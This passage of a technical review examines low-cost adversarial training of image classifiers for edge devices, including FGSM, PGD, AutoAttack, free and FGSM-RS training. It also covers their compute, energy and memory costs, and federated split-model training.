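# Low-cost adversarial training for edge devices and its resistance to stronger attacks

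## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the attacks used to test it

Adversarial training trains a classifier to give the same answer when an input is changed in small, deliberately chosen ways. An image classifier that labels a photograph correctly may mislabel a copy in which an attacker has brightened or darkened chosen pixels, even though a person sees no difference. Adversarial training generates such copies during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. The standard version runs a multi-step attack on every batch of training data, which makes training several times slower. Edge devices, such as phones, cameras and sensors, run models where the data arise and have limited compute, memory and energy, so few could train this way. Versions that need less computation train against a weaker attack, but the finished classifier may withstand only that attack.

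### Small changes and the budget that limits them

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. If a classifier classifies an input $x$ correctly, an adversarial example is another valid input $z$, at a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ from $x$, that the classifier assigns to a different class. The bound $\varepsilon$ is called the perturbation budget.

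Most of this literature measures distance with the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single input value. CIFAR-10, the standard test bed, consists of 60,000 color images in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, an attacker may change all of these numbers at once, each by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

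A linear classifier shows why such a small budget can be enough. Suppose it has four inputs, computes the score $w^\top x$ (each input times its weight, summed), and answers "yes" when the score is positive. The correct answer is "yes", so the attacker wants a lower score. The attacker can lower it the most by moving each input by the full budget, 8/255 or about 0.031, against the sign of its weight.

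| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −3 | 1 | −2 | |
| Original value | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.200 | +0.100 |
| Change | −0.031 | +0.031 | −0.031 | +0.031 | −0.251 |
| Altered value | 0.469 | 0.331 | 0.369 | 0.231 | −0.151 |

The answer flips to "no". The score fell by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights (8 in this case), and no other change within the budget could have lowered it further. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that this sum grows with the number of inputs while the budget per input stays fixed. For a CIFAR-sized input with weights of magnitude 0.01, the attack shifts the score by about 0.96. Random noise within the same budget typically shifts it by only about 0.01, because the random changes to each input mostly cancel. A model can therefore withstand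 noise and still fail against an attack of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues used this attack, with a much larger budget of 0.25, to raise a linear model's error rate from 1.6% to 99% at telling handwritten 3s from 7s.

They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they too are close to linear around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts some doubt on that explanation, reporting markedly more non-linearity along the direction of the attack than along a random direction. The attack still works on ordinary deep networks, but where the loss is curved, a single step only estimates the worst-case change to the input.

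Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the ℓ∞ budget a highly limited picture of real threats, since an attacker may instead rotate an object or put a sticker on it. They defend its use because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions, but a model that succeeds under it may still fail under those conditions.

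### Training against the worst allowed change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimization problem. For a training set of $n$ examples it takes this form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

The pair $(x_i, y_i)$ is the $i$-th input and its correct label, and $\delta$ is a change to that input. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the allowed changes; under the ℓ∞ budget, these are all $\delta$ whose entries lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The loss $L$ is large when the network, with weights $\theta$, gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst allowed change. The sum, divided by $n$, averages this worst-case loss over the training set, and the outer minimum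 means that training chooses the weights to make this average small. Ordinary training is the same problem with $\delta$ fixed at zero.

The attacker solves the inner problem and the trainer solves the outer one. Solving the inner problem exactly for a deep network would take too much computation, so every practical form of adversarial training uses an attack to approximate the maximum. Each training step runs the attack to get $\delta$, holds $\delta$ fixed, and updates the weights as usual on $x+\delta$. By Danskin's theorem, this update follows a descent direction for the worst-case loss if $\delta$ is a true maximizer and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

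They also found that very small networks can fail at adversarial training, which matters a good deal for small devices. They trained networks of increasing size on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The smallest learned the task well from unaltered images, but when trained against a strong attack, they predicted the same class for every image. Separating whole boxes around the data points takes a more complicated decision boundary than separating the points themselves.

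### The attacks, from weak to strong

**FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, is the table above carried over to any differentiable model:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how the loss changes with each input value, and the attack takes one full-sized step in the direction of the gradient's sign. This step gives the exact worst case for a linear model, but for a deep network it does so only if the loss keeps rising in the same direction up to the edge of the budget.

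**PGD**, projected gradient descent, drops that assumption. It takes many steps of a smaller size $\alpha$ and computes the gradient anew at each point:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the result to the allowed set. For ℓ∞, it clips every entry of the total change to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. Because the search can end on a poor local peak, testers usually run it from several random points inside the budget. These runs are called restarts, and the model fails on an input if any of them succeeds.

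Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was less accurate under attacks with more steps. Its accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) was 87.3%. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Restarts also lowered accuracy on the group's MNIST network, from 93.2% with one run of 40-step PGD to 90.4% with twenty runs.

PGD can also miss adversarial examples, and Croce and Hein identified two causes. The first is the fixed step size. If it is badly chosen, the loss stops rising after a few iterations, so using many steps does not guarantee a strong attack. The second is the usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient approaches zero when the network assigns almost all the probability to its predicted class. Multiplying all the network's output scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it can push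 every probability so close to 0 or 1 that the computed gradient is exactly zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, so the network looks robust even if it is not.

**AutoAttack** is Croce and Hein's answer, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose:

- APGD with cross-entropy is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with a step of twice the budget, halves the step when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
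- APGD with the "difference of logits ratio" replaces the loss. It divides the gap between the correct class and its best rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that any rescaling cancels out. AutoAttack uses a targeted form, which aims in turn at each of the nine likeliest wrong classes.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, where the two APGD attacks look for the highest loss inside a fixed budget.
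- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 of them, and keeps those that help, judging only by the model's output scores.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The next table gives Croce and Hein's results for three CIFAR-10 defenses at a budget of about 8/255: the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and two defenses from 2020, one by Pang and colleagues and one by Xiao and colleagues.

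| Accuracy (%) | Mądry and colleagues | Pang and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 87.14 | 93.52 | 79.28 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 44.75 | 89.48 | 39.99 |
| APGD, targeted logit ratio | 44.28 | 0.00 | 32.34 |
| FAB | 44.75 | 0.00 | 79.28 |
| Square Attack | 53.10 | 35.82 | 20.44 |
| All four together | 44.04 | 0.00 | 18.50 |
| Original paper's claim | 47.04 | 31.4 | 52.4 |

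The choice of gradient attack hardly matters for the adversarially trained network, but it greatly affects the result for the other two. A tester using only the first attack would have measured 89% robust accuracy for Pang and colleagues' model, and a tester using only FAB would have found no weakness in Xiao and colleagues' model. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one of 49 models without random components, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

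Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test. Carlini and colleagues say testers should also study the particular defense and design an attack against it, since every off-the-shelf attack was developed against older defenses. More thorough attacks also take longer. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) measured 70.28% robust accuracy for one CIFAR-10 model in 272 seconds with plain cross-entropy APGD, and 67.29% in 1,938 seconds with the targeted form. Their hybrid, which starts on cross-entropy and switches to the logit ratio, lowered accuracy to 67.44% in 275 seconds.

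### Why surviving a weak attack proves little

An attack may miss the most damaging change to an input, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy. A weak attack gives a looser limit. FGSM results therefore overstate robustness somewhat, as in the drop from 56.1% to 45.8% above. The problem is worse when the weak attack was also used in training.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains that a network can reach a low loss on FGSM examples in two ways, which the training objective rewards equally. The network can become robust, so that no allowed change to the input raises the loss much. Or its loss surface can become sharply curved near each training point, so that the gradient there points in a harmless direction and FGSM produces weak examples.

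They found the second outcome in an Inception v3 network trained on single-step examples from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. A single-step attack computed on the network itself caused an error rate of 26.6%, while the same kind of attack computed on a different, undefended network caused 36.3%. Examples computed on the trained network were also weaker against other models, which indicates that training had weakened the examples themselves and not only made the network more resistant to strong ones. *Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports a more extreme case, in which a CIFAR-10 network trained on plain FGSM had 85.18% clean accuracy but 0.00% accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

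Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are no use for finding adversarial examples, although the examples still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from a single conference and found that seven depended on gradient masking. They broke six of those completely and one partially. They judged that adversarial training with PGD did not depend on it. Masking can be unintentional. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats it as a matter of degree.

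Athalye and colleagues list symptoms that a tester can check:

- a one-step attack beats an iterative one;
- an attack without gradients beats one with them, as Square Attack beats cross-entropy APGD on Pang and colleagues' model;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
- a larger budget does not help the attacker, or an unlimited one leaves some accuracy standing.

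A clean bill on all of these is reassuring but not conclusive; the list, by their own account, may not catch every case.

### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD use the model's gradients, so the attacker needs access to the model. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes four settings. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the details of the defense. A score-based attacker can only submit inputs and read the output probabilities. A label-only (or decision-based) attacker sees only the predicted class. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, computes adversarial examples for it, and tries them on the target.

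Attacks are generally weaker when the attacker knows less about the model. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 50.0% accuracy under white-box 7-step PGD, 64.2% when the adversarial examples came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy without adversarial training. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) reports that label-only attacks need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, but still regards them and score-based attacks as the most realistic.

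Carlini and colleagues nevertheless recommend white-box testing, because a defender cannot count on keeping the design secret and because a model that truly withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands less informed ones, but not the reverse. This advice seems to apply strongly to a device that an attacker can buy and take home. Readers of the device literature may be confused by the terms in *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024), which uses "gray-box" for the score-based setting and reserves "black-box" for label-only access.

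### Training for a device and training on a device

Edge devices range from recent phones, with capable processors and gigabytes of memory, to microcontrollers with power budgets of milliwatts and memory counted in kilobytes. Machine learning on microcontrollers is called TinyML. The chips that Costa and Pinto studied typically have a single core and cannot run a Unix-like operating system. Models for these chips usually go through quantization, which replaces the network's 32-bit numbers with lower-precision ones, most often 8-bit integers.

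A model that runs on an edge device need not be trained there. In April 2024, Costa and Pinto described training on such devices as a research topic in its infancy. Developers trained models in cloud-like environments and used the devices only for inference, the step in which a finished model classifies new inputs. "Adversarial training for edge devices" can therefore mean that a workstation or server trains a small model, which the developer then quantizes and installs. It can also mean that the device itself runs the attack and updates the weights, which is far more demanding. Much of the evidence comes from neither case. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network and Tramèr and colleagues' Inception models were built for much more powerful hardware, and their robustness may not carry over to a network small enough for a microcontroller.

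For a given architecture, adversarial training adds computation only during training, not at inference. It changes the values of the weights but not their number, so the device performs the same arithmetic per input. Costa and Pinto say this is why training-based defenses move easily to microcontrollers, whereas defenses that clean up each input need extra computation every time. Inference would still take more computation if a robust model had to be larger than an ordinary one to learn the task at all, as the MNIST experiments suggest it may.

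## What adversarial training costs on a small device

Adversarial training multiplies training time and energy use roughly in proportion to the number of attack steps. It adds very little to peak memory, the most memory that training uses at once. An attack that needs less computation therefore helps when time or battery is limited, but helps much less when memory is.

### Counting passes

For each training batch, a forward pass computes the network's outputs and the loss, and a backward pass works back from the loss through the layers to compute the gradients. Together they make one forward-backward pass, a convenient unit for measuring how much computation training takes.

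- Standard training takes 1 pass per batch, for the weight update.
- FGSM-RS, single-step training in which FGSM starts from a random point inside the budget, takes 2 passes, one for the attack and one for the weight update. Drawing the random point takes no pass.
- Training with K-step PGD takes K + 1 passes, which follows from the description in *FedProphet* by Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024).

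This count somewhat overstates the price of an attack. Most of the work in a network is matrix multiplication. Suppose a layer computes $Y = WX$ from its input $X$ and weights $W$, and $\Delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $Y$. The backward pass then computes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial X} = W^\top \Delta, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \Delta X^\top$$

*TrainDeeploy* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2026) points out that each multiplication in the forward pass requires two more in the backward pass. An attack changes only the input, so it needs $\partial L/\partial X$ but not $\partial L/\partial W$. Software that skips the weight gradients during the attack does two multiplications per layer for each attack step and three for each weight update. K-step PGD training therefore takes $(2K+3)/3$ times as much computation as standard training. For ten steps, that is 7.7 times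 as much, compared with 11 times if the weight gradients are computed at every step. For FGSM-RS, it is 1.7 times instead of 2.

### A worked example in hours and kilojoules

In *Growing Efficient Accurate and Robust Neural Networks on the Edge*, Sundaresha and Shanbhag (2024) measured ordinary training on the Nvidia Jetson Xavier NX, a small computer with a graphics processor and 8 GB of memory. Training a version of the VGG-19 image classifier, cut down to 5% of its usual size, on CIFAR-10 took 267 minutes and used 73 kilojoules, an average of about 4.6 watts.

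The values in the table are these two figures multiplied by the number of passes. This assumes every pass takes the same time and energy, and that adversarial training uses the same network and the same number of epochs (complete runs through the training set). For scale, a 5,000 mAh phone battery at 3.85 volts stores about 69 kJ.

| Training method | Passes per batch | Time | Energy | Phone batteries |
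|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (measured) | 1 | 4.5 hours | 73 kJ | 1.1 |
| FGSM-RS (estimate) | 2 | 8.9 hours | 146 kJ | 2.1 |
| PGD-7 (estimate) | 8 | 35.6 hours | 584 kJ | 8.4 |
| PGD-10 (estimate) | 11 | 49.0 hours | 803 kJ | 11.6 |

The estimates for PGD are probably too high. Loading data takes the same time regardless of the number of attack steps, and software that skips the weight gradients would reduce PGD-10 to about 34 hours and 560 kJ. Learning-rate schedules that need fewer epochs would lower every figure, including those for the other methods. However, a network this small may not have the capacity to learn the harder task, and using a larger one would increase all of these figures.

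The ratio between the methods' training times is more reliable than the estimates in hours. Replacing PGD-10 with FGSM-RS removes nine of eleven passes, which saves about 80% of the time and energy. On a battery-powered device, this could make it practical to train overnight on a charger when training would otherwise hardly be worth attempting.

### Why fewer attack steps save little memory

During inference, a device can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it. During training, it has to keep each layer's input $X$ in memory until the backward pass returns to that layer, because the weight gradient, $\Delta X^\top$, depends on $X$. These stored values, called activations, take up memory in proportion to the batch size, while the memory for the weights doesn't depend on it.

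*Enable Deep Learning on Mobile Devices* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the activations of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, are 13.9 times the size of its parameters at a batch size of 16. MobileNetV2, which was designed for phones, has far fewer parameters, but its activations are not much smaller. Training it at the same batch size takes close to 1 GB of memory.

Each step of an attack stores activations, uses them to compute the gradient at the input, and frees the memory before the next step begins. Peak memory is therefore about the same with ten steps as with one or none. The main addition that stays in memory between steps is the perturbation, which is as large as the input batch. For 16 color images of 224 by 224 pixels in 32-bit numbers, that is 9.6 MB, or about 1% of the MobileNetV2 total. Switching from PGD-10 to FGSM-RS would leave the memory requirement near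 1 GB.

Whether 1 GB is too much depends on the device. *FedProphet* lists 4 GB of memory for Apple's A12 phone chip and 8 GB for the A17. The operating system and other apps use the same memory, and *FedProphet* assumes that at most 20% of it is free for training, which is 0.8 GB with the A12 and 1.6 GB with the A17. The Model A, an early Raspberry Pi, has 256 MB in total.

Microcontrollers have far less memory. The STM32F7, which several TinyML projects use, has 320 KB of working memory, about one three-thousandth of what MobileNetV2 needs. Cutting the batch to a single image would reduce the requirement to roughly 60 MB, still nearly 200 times what the chip has.

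Several techniques reduce the memory at a price in computation or flexibility:

- **Gradient checkpointing** keeps only some of the activations and recomputes the others during the backward pass. For $n$ equal layers in $k$ segments, storage falls from the order of $n$ to the order of $n/k + k$. With 100 layers and 10 segments, this is about 20 layers' worth. The recomputation costs up to one more forward pass each time, and adversarial training would pay that price at every attack step.
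- **Swapping** moves data between working memory and storage. Tang and colleagues found that these transfers could take up most of the training time, and every attack step requires more of them. A single-step attack does help here, since it reduces the number of transfers even though it does not reduce the peak.
- **Training only the biases**, the constants that each layer adds to its output, avoids storing most activations, because the gradient for a bias does not contain $X$. TinyTL, a method that Cai and colleagues describe, does this and adds small trainable modules to make up for the frozen weights. On a dataset of car photographs, it matched the accuracy of training the full network with 4.6 times less memory.

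Training fewer parameters does not always save much memory. Cai and colleagues give the example of updating only the batch-normalization layers, which rescale a network's intermediate values. These layers contain very few parameters, but training them still took 326 MB at a batch size of 8, because the device had to store their inputs.

### What on-device systems train today

Systems for very small devices mostly adapt networks already trained elsewhere. Wang and colleagues built TrainDeeploy, a compiler for this kind of work. It takes a network written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and derives the backward pass in advance. It then assigns every intermediate value a place in memory and generates C code for the chip.

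In their main test, Wang and colleagues used a small image classifier with 280,000 parameters that combines convolutional layers with two attention blocks. The target chip had eight processor cores, an accelerator for matrix multiplication, 128 KB of fast local memory, 2 MB of slower on-chip memory and 32 MB outside the chip. They ran the code in a simulator, not on a physical chip. Training reached up to 11 weight updates per second, with one image per update.

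In these tests, the convolutional layers were frozen and only the classifier head, the last attention block, or the last two blocks were trained. Some versions used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix and learns a small correction to it. For a $d \times k$ matrix, LoRA trains two thin matrices with $r(d+k)$ entries in total. With $r = 4$, this reduced the number of trained parameters by a factor of 15, but the memory for activations and gradients fell by only 19–23% because LoRA shrinks the gradients but not the activations.

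None of these experiments included an attack. Adding one would offset some of the computation saved. Ordinary fine-tuning can stop the backward pass at the earliest layer it trains, but an attack needs the gradient at the pixels, so its backward pass must also go through the frozen layers. One forward pass through this network takes 67 million operations, so an attack step would take about 134 million, regardless of which layers the device trains. The table adds this estimate to the published operation count for an ordinary update. The accuracy figures come from adapting the network to satellite photographs with 50 images per class.

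| Part trained | Accuracy (%) | Ordinary update (million operations) | With 1 attack step (estimate) | With 10 attack steps (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier head | 76.7 | 71 | 205 | 1,411 |
| Last two blocks, with LoRA | 80.5 | 104 | 238 | 1,444 |
| Last two blocks, all weights | 81.5 | 126 | 260 | 1,466 |
| Whole network | 64.9 | 201 | 335 | 1,541 |

When a device trains the whole network, one attack step multiplies the computation per update by 1.7, which agrees with the earlier formula. If it trains only the classifier head, one step multiplies the computation by 2.9, and ten steps multiply it by about 20. The attack takes up a larger share of the computation when the device trains less of the network. It is also unclear how robust a network could become if only its last layers were trained.

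Wang and colleagues compare their work with earlier systems that fit into even less memory. TTE trains parts of a network with 480,000 parameters in 173 KB on the STM32F7. MiniLearn removes most of the convolutional weights to save computation, which lowers accuracy by up to 10%. POET can train ResNet-18, with 11 million parameters, on a chip with 256 KB of working memory, but it relies on a 32 GB memory card to store the activations.

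Sundaresha and Shanbhag went further in one respect, training complete networks on the physical Jetson board. Their method, GEARnn, starts with a very small network and trains it on unaltered images. It then widens the network once, trains it again, and finishes with altered images. For the small VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, this took 596 minutes and 155 kJ. Training a network of the same size on altered images from the start took 1,543 minutes and 522 kJ. (Comparing this with the 267 minutes of the worked example would exaggerate the cost of the altered images, since the runs belong to separate comparisons. Sundaresha and Shanbhag put the usual increase at three to four times.)

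The reported robust accuracy is 83.5% for GEARnn and 85.7% for the longer training, measured on CIFAR-10-C, a set of images with common corruptions such as snow, blur and JPEG compression. These corruptions are not chosen to mislead a particular network, so the scores do not measure resistance to attacks.

GEARnn's savings may not carry over to adversarial training either. Sundaresha and Shanbhag attribute them partly to starting on unaltered images, which resemble the altered ones because both consist mainly of low spatial frequencies (broad shapes more than fine detail). Adversarial changes lie at high frequencies, and they say training against such changes may not benefit from the same start. Memory was limited even on this 8 GB board, so they used three versions of each image instead of four and considered fewer new neurons when widening the network.

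### Splitting the model across many devices

Federated learning spreads training over many devices. A server sends the current model to some of them, each trains it on its own data, and the server averages the weights they send back. The data stay on the devices, but each device still needs enough memory to train the whole model.

The two obvious ways around this both reduce accuracy. One is to give every device a small model. In the *FedProphet* experiments on CIFAR-10, a small network reached 66.6% clean and 54.3% robust accuracy, while a network that needed five times the memory reached 79.7% and 56.8%. The other is to let weak devices skip the attack and train normally. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried this in *FADE*, also on CIFAR-10. When only 20% of the devices trained adversarially, robust accuracy fell from 33.3% to 19.2%.

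FADE and FedProphet, both from a group at Duke University and Accenture, instead cut the network into modules of one or more consecutive layers. Each module gets a small output layer that predicts the class from the module's features, which provides a loss. A device can then train one module without running a backward pass through the others. The attack is also confined to that module, where it changes the pixels if the module is the first, or the features from the previous module otherwise. The device therefore stores activations for only one module, and each attack step takes less computation. In FedProphet's version of VGG16, a common image classifier, the most compute-intensive module accounts for about 30% of the computation in a full forward pass.

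The modules have to fit together for the whole network to be robust. Let $z_m$ be the features that leave module $m$, and $\Delta z_m$ the shift in them when an attack changes the module's input by $\delta_{m-1}$. FedProphet's condition for every module before the last is

$$\max_{\|\delta_{m-1}\| \le \epsilon_{m-1}} \|\Delta z_m\| \le \epsilon_m$$

If the image can change by at most $\epsilon_0$, the first module's output can shift by at most $\epsilon_1$. The second module then has to keep its output shift within $\epsilon_2$ for any input shift up to $\epsilon_1$, and so on. The last module has to keep the loss low under the largest shift that can reach it.

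In FADE, each device picks one of its modules at random in every round, and stronger devices use fewer, larger modules. FedProphet instead trains the modules in order from the input onwards and freezes each one when it is done. It also penalizes large features, which helps limit $\Delta z_m$. The theoretical limits were larger than necessary, and training against them could lower accuracy or even fail. The server therefore measures how far attacks actually shift the features and uses that to set the next module's budget. It raises the budget when clean accuracy is too high relative to robust accuracy and lowers it when clean accuracy is too low. Devices with memory and speed to spare train some of the following modules at the same time.

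Both systems trained with PGD-10 under an ℓ∞ budget. FADE's tests also used PGD-10, while FedProphet's used PGD-20 and AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. The table gives FedProphet's PGD-20 results. In the FADE rows, 20% of the devices trained the whole model and the rest trained single modules.

| System and test | Whole model, clean / robust (%) | Split model, clean / robust (%) | Memory saved on a weak device |
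|---|---|---|---|
| FADE, Fashion-MNIST, 2 modules | 78.4 / 66.9 | 78.7 / 66.7 | over 40% |
| FADE, CIFAR-10, 2 modules | 64.7 / 33.3 | 65.4 / 32.2 | over 40% |
| FADE, CIFAR-10, 4 modules | 64.7 / 33.3 | 63.2 / 29.3 | over 70% |
| FedProphet, CIFAR-10, even mix of devices | 79.7 / 56.8 | 77.8 / 59.2 | 302 MB to 60 MB |
| FedProphet, CIFAR-10, more weak devices | 79.7 / 56.8 | 76.5 / 59.5 | 302 MB to 60 MB |
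| FedProphet, Caltech-256, even mix of devices | 46.6 / 19.8 | 45.0 / 19.7 | 1,130 MB to 224 MB |
| FedProphet, Caltech-256, more weak devices | 46.6 / 19.8 | 43.4 / 14.9 | 1,130 MB to 224 MB |

FedProphet has stronger evidence than FADE. Its memory figures include weights, gradients, optimizer data and activations, whereas FADE's include only the parameters that a device loads, which omits the largest item. FADE was also tested only against the attack used in its training, which can make a model look more robust than it is. Tang and colleagues conclude that FedProphet keeps accuracy and robustness comparable to whole-model training in all settings. That seems overstated for the last row, where robust accuracy dropped by almost five points on a dataset of larger images in 256 classes.

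Both sets of results come from simulated devices, not real phones or sensors. FADE's 100 devices were portions of a dataset, and its savings were calculated from the model. FedProphet also divided its data among 100 simulated devices, and gave them the speed, memory and storage bandwidth of real products. Most of these products were laptop and desktop graphics cards, with a few embedded boards and the two Apple phone chips. In this emulation, FedProphet was 1.9 to 10.8 times faster than whole-model training, largely because it avoided swapping. It still needed about 26 hours for CIFAR-10 with an even mix of devices.

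A 60 MB requirement is realistic for many phones, but it is almost 190 times the working memory of an STM32F7. FADE also keeps the same number of attack steps, so each module still needs eleven passes per batch. Tang and colleagues present FADE as a complement to faster methods that replace PGD with FGSM, but leave combining them to future work.

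## Single-step training with a random start

The simplest way to reduce the computation in adversarial training is to use FGSM as the attack and compute the gradient at the unaltered images (a zero start). This takes two passes per batch instead of the eight that PGD-7 needs. Researchers dismissed the method for years because networks trained this way had no resistance to multi-step attacks.

Mądry and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255. The wider one correctly classified 90.3% of unaltered images and 95.1% of FGSM examples, but 0.0% of images altered by 7-step PGD. The narrower one scored 87.4%, 90.9% and 0.0%.

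Both networks did better on attacked images than on unaltered ones, although an attack should make images harder to classify. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports the same effect, called "label leaking", on ImageNet. One network there scored 76.6% on unaltered images and 86.2% to 88.7% on FGSM examples. FGSM computes its change from the correct label in one predictable step, so a network can learn to infer the label from the change. The effect disappeared under an iterative attack, presumably because its changes are harder to predict.

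### R+FGSM, an earlier random start

Tramèr and colleagues had found that the loss surface of such networks was sharply curved close to each image. If the curvature is confined to that small region, a gradient measured a short distance away should point in a more useful direction. Their attack, R+FGSM, therefore takes a random step before the gradient step:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(z), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

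$$x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

The first line draws a random number for every pixel value and keeps only its sign, so each value moves up or down by α. The second line takes an ordinary FGSM step from the new point and uses the rest of the budget.

Tramèr and colleagues created the R+FGSM attack by adding a random step of ε/2 before their single-step attack. This raised the error rate of the Inception v3 network trained with single-step examples from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than a gradient step against this network.

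R+FGSM was disappointing as a training method. An MNIST network trained on R+FGSM examples for 100 epochs correctly classified over 90% of such examples, but only 18.0% of images attacked with 20-step PGD.

The step sizes limit which examples the network trains on. With α = ε/2, the random move and the gradient move are equally large, so they either cancel and leave a pixel value unchanged or add up to a change of the full ε. If the two signs are independent, about half of the values stay unchanged, and the average change is only ε/2.

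Work on random starts continued with *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018), which reports that a random start helped one-step training avoid both label leaking and gradient masking. But the method that revived interest in single-step training came from a different line of work.

### "Free" adversarial training

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, proposed getting the attack from computation that training does anyway. To update the weights, an ordinary backward pass already computes the gradient at the input of every layer except the first. Continuing through the first layer gives the gradient at the pixels for very little extra work. The free method uses both results of this one pass:

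1. Add the current perturbation δ to the batch and run one forward-backward pass.
2. Update the weights with the weight gradients.
3. Add ε times the sign of the pixel gradient to δ, and clip δ to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Repeat on the same batch until it has gone through m times, then move on to the next batch.

The repetition is necessary because each pass moves the perturbation only once. With m = 8, each batch gets eight attack steps, although the weights also change between them. The trainer divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of passes constant. Each new batch starts with the perturbation left over from the previous batch.

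Shafahi and colleagues compared this method with PGD-7 training on CIFAR-10, using a wide residual network and a budget of 8/255. The robust accuracy below is measured against 20-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01 | 0.00 | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45 | 33.41 | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83 | 40.73 | 800 |
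| Free, m = 8 | 85.96 | 46.33 | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94 | 45.94 | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25 | 45.53 | 5,418 |

With m = 8, the free method matched PGD-7 in about a seventh of the time and took barely longer than ordinary training. More repetitions lowered clean accuracy, and going beyond m = 8 did not improve robustness further. Repeating batches also means that the network trains on fewer different batches in the same number of passes and may forget what it learned from earlier ones.

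Thirteen hours is still a long time for CIFAR-10. Wong and colleagues noticed that the perturbation left over from the previous batch is unrelated to the images in the new one. They suspected that the method worked mainly because the attack started somewhere other than zero. If so, a random start would work as well, and training would not need to repeat batches.

### FGSM-RS line by line

The resulting method, which later papers call FGSM-RS, has four steps for each batch:

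1. **Random start.** Draw a perturbation δ whose entries are independent and uniform between −ε and ε.
2. **Signed step.** Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ and add α times its sign to δ.
3. **Clipping.** Set any entry of δ above ε to ε, and any entry below −ε to −ε.
4. **Weight update.** Compute the loss at x + δ and update the weights as in ordinary training.

This is PGD training with a single iteration and an unusually large step size. Step 2 computes the gradient at the random starting point, not at the original image.

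For a budget of 8/255, Wong and colleagues recommend α = 10/255, which is 1.25 times the budget. The next table shows how four pixel values change during the attack with these settings, in units of 1/255. It omits a further clip that keeps the brightness itself within the valid range.

| Random start | Gradient sign | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | + | +3 | +3 |
| +5 | + | +15 | +8 |
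| +6 | − | −4 | −4 |
| +1 | − | −9 | −8 |

All four values finish on the side that the gradient favors, but only two of them use the full budget.

Unlike R+FGSM, FGSM-RS can start anywhere within the budget, and its step is at least twice as large. To separate the effects of these two changes, Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks with every combination of start and step, using a budget of 0.3 and ten random seeds. The third column, derived from the first two, gives the possible changes to a pixel value in the direction of the gradient sign.

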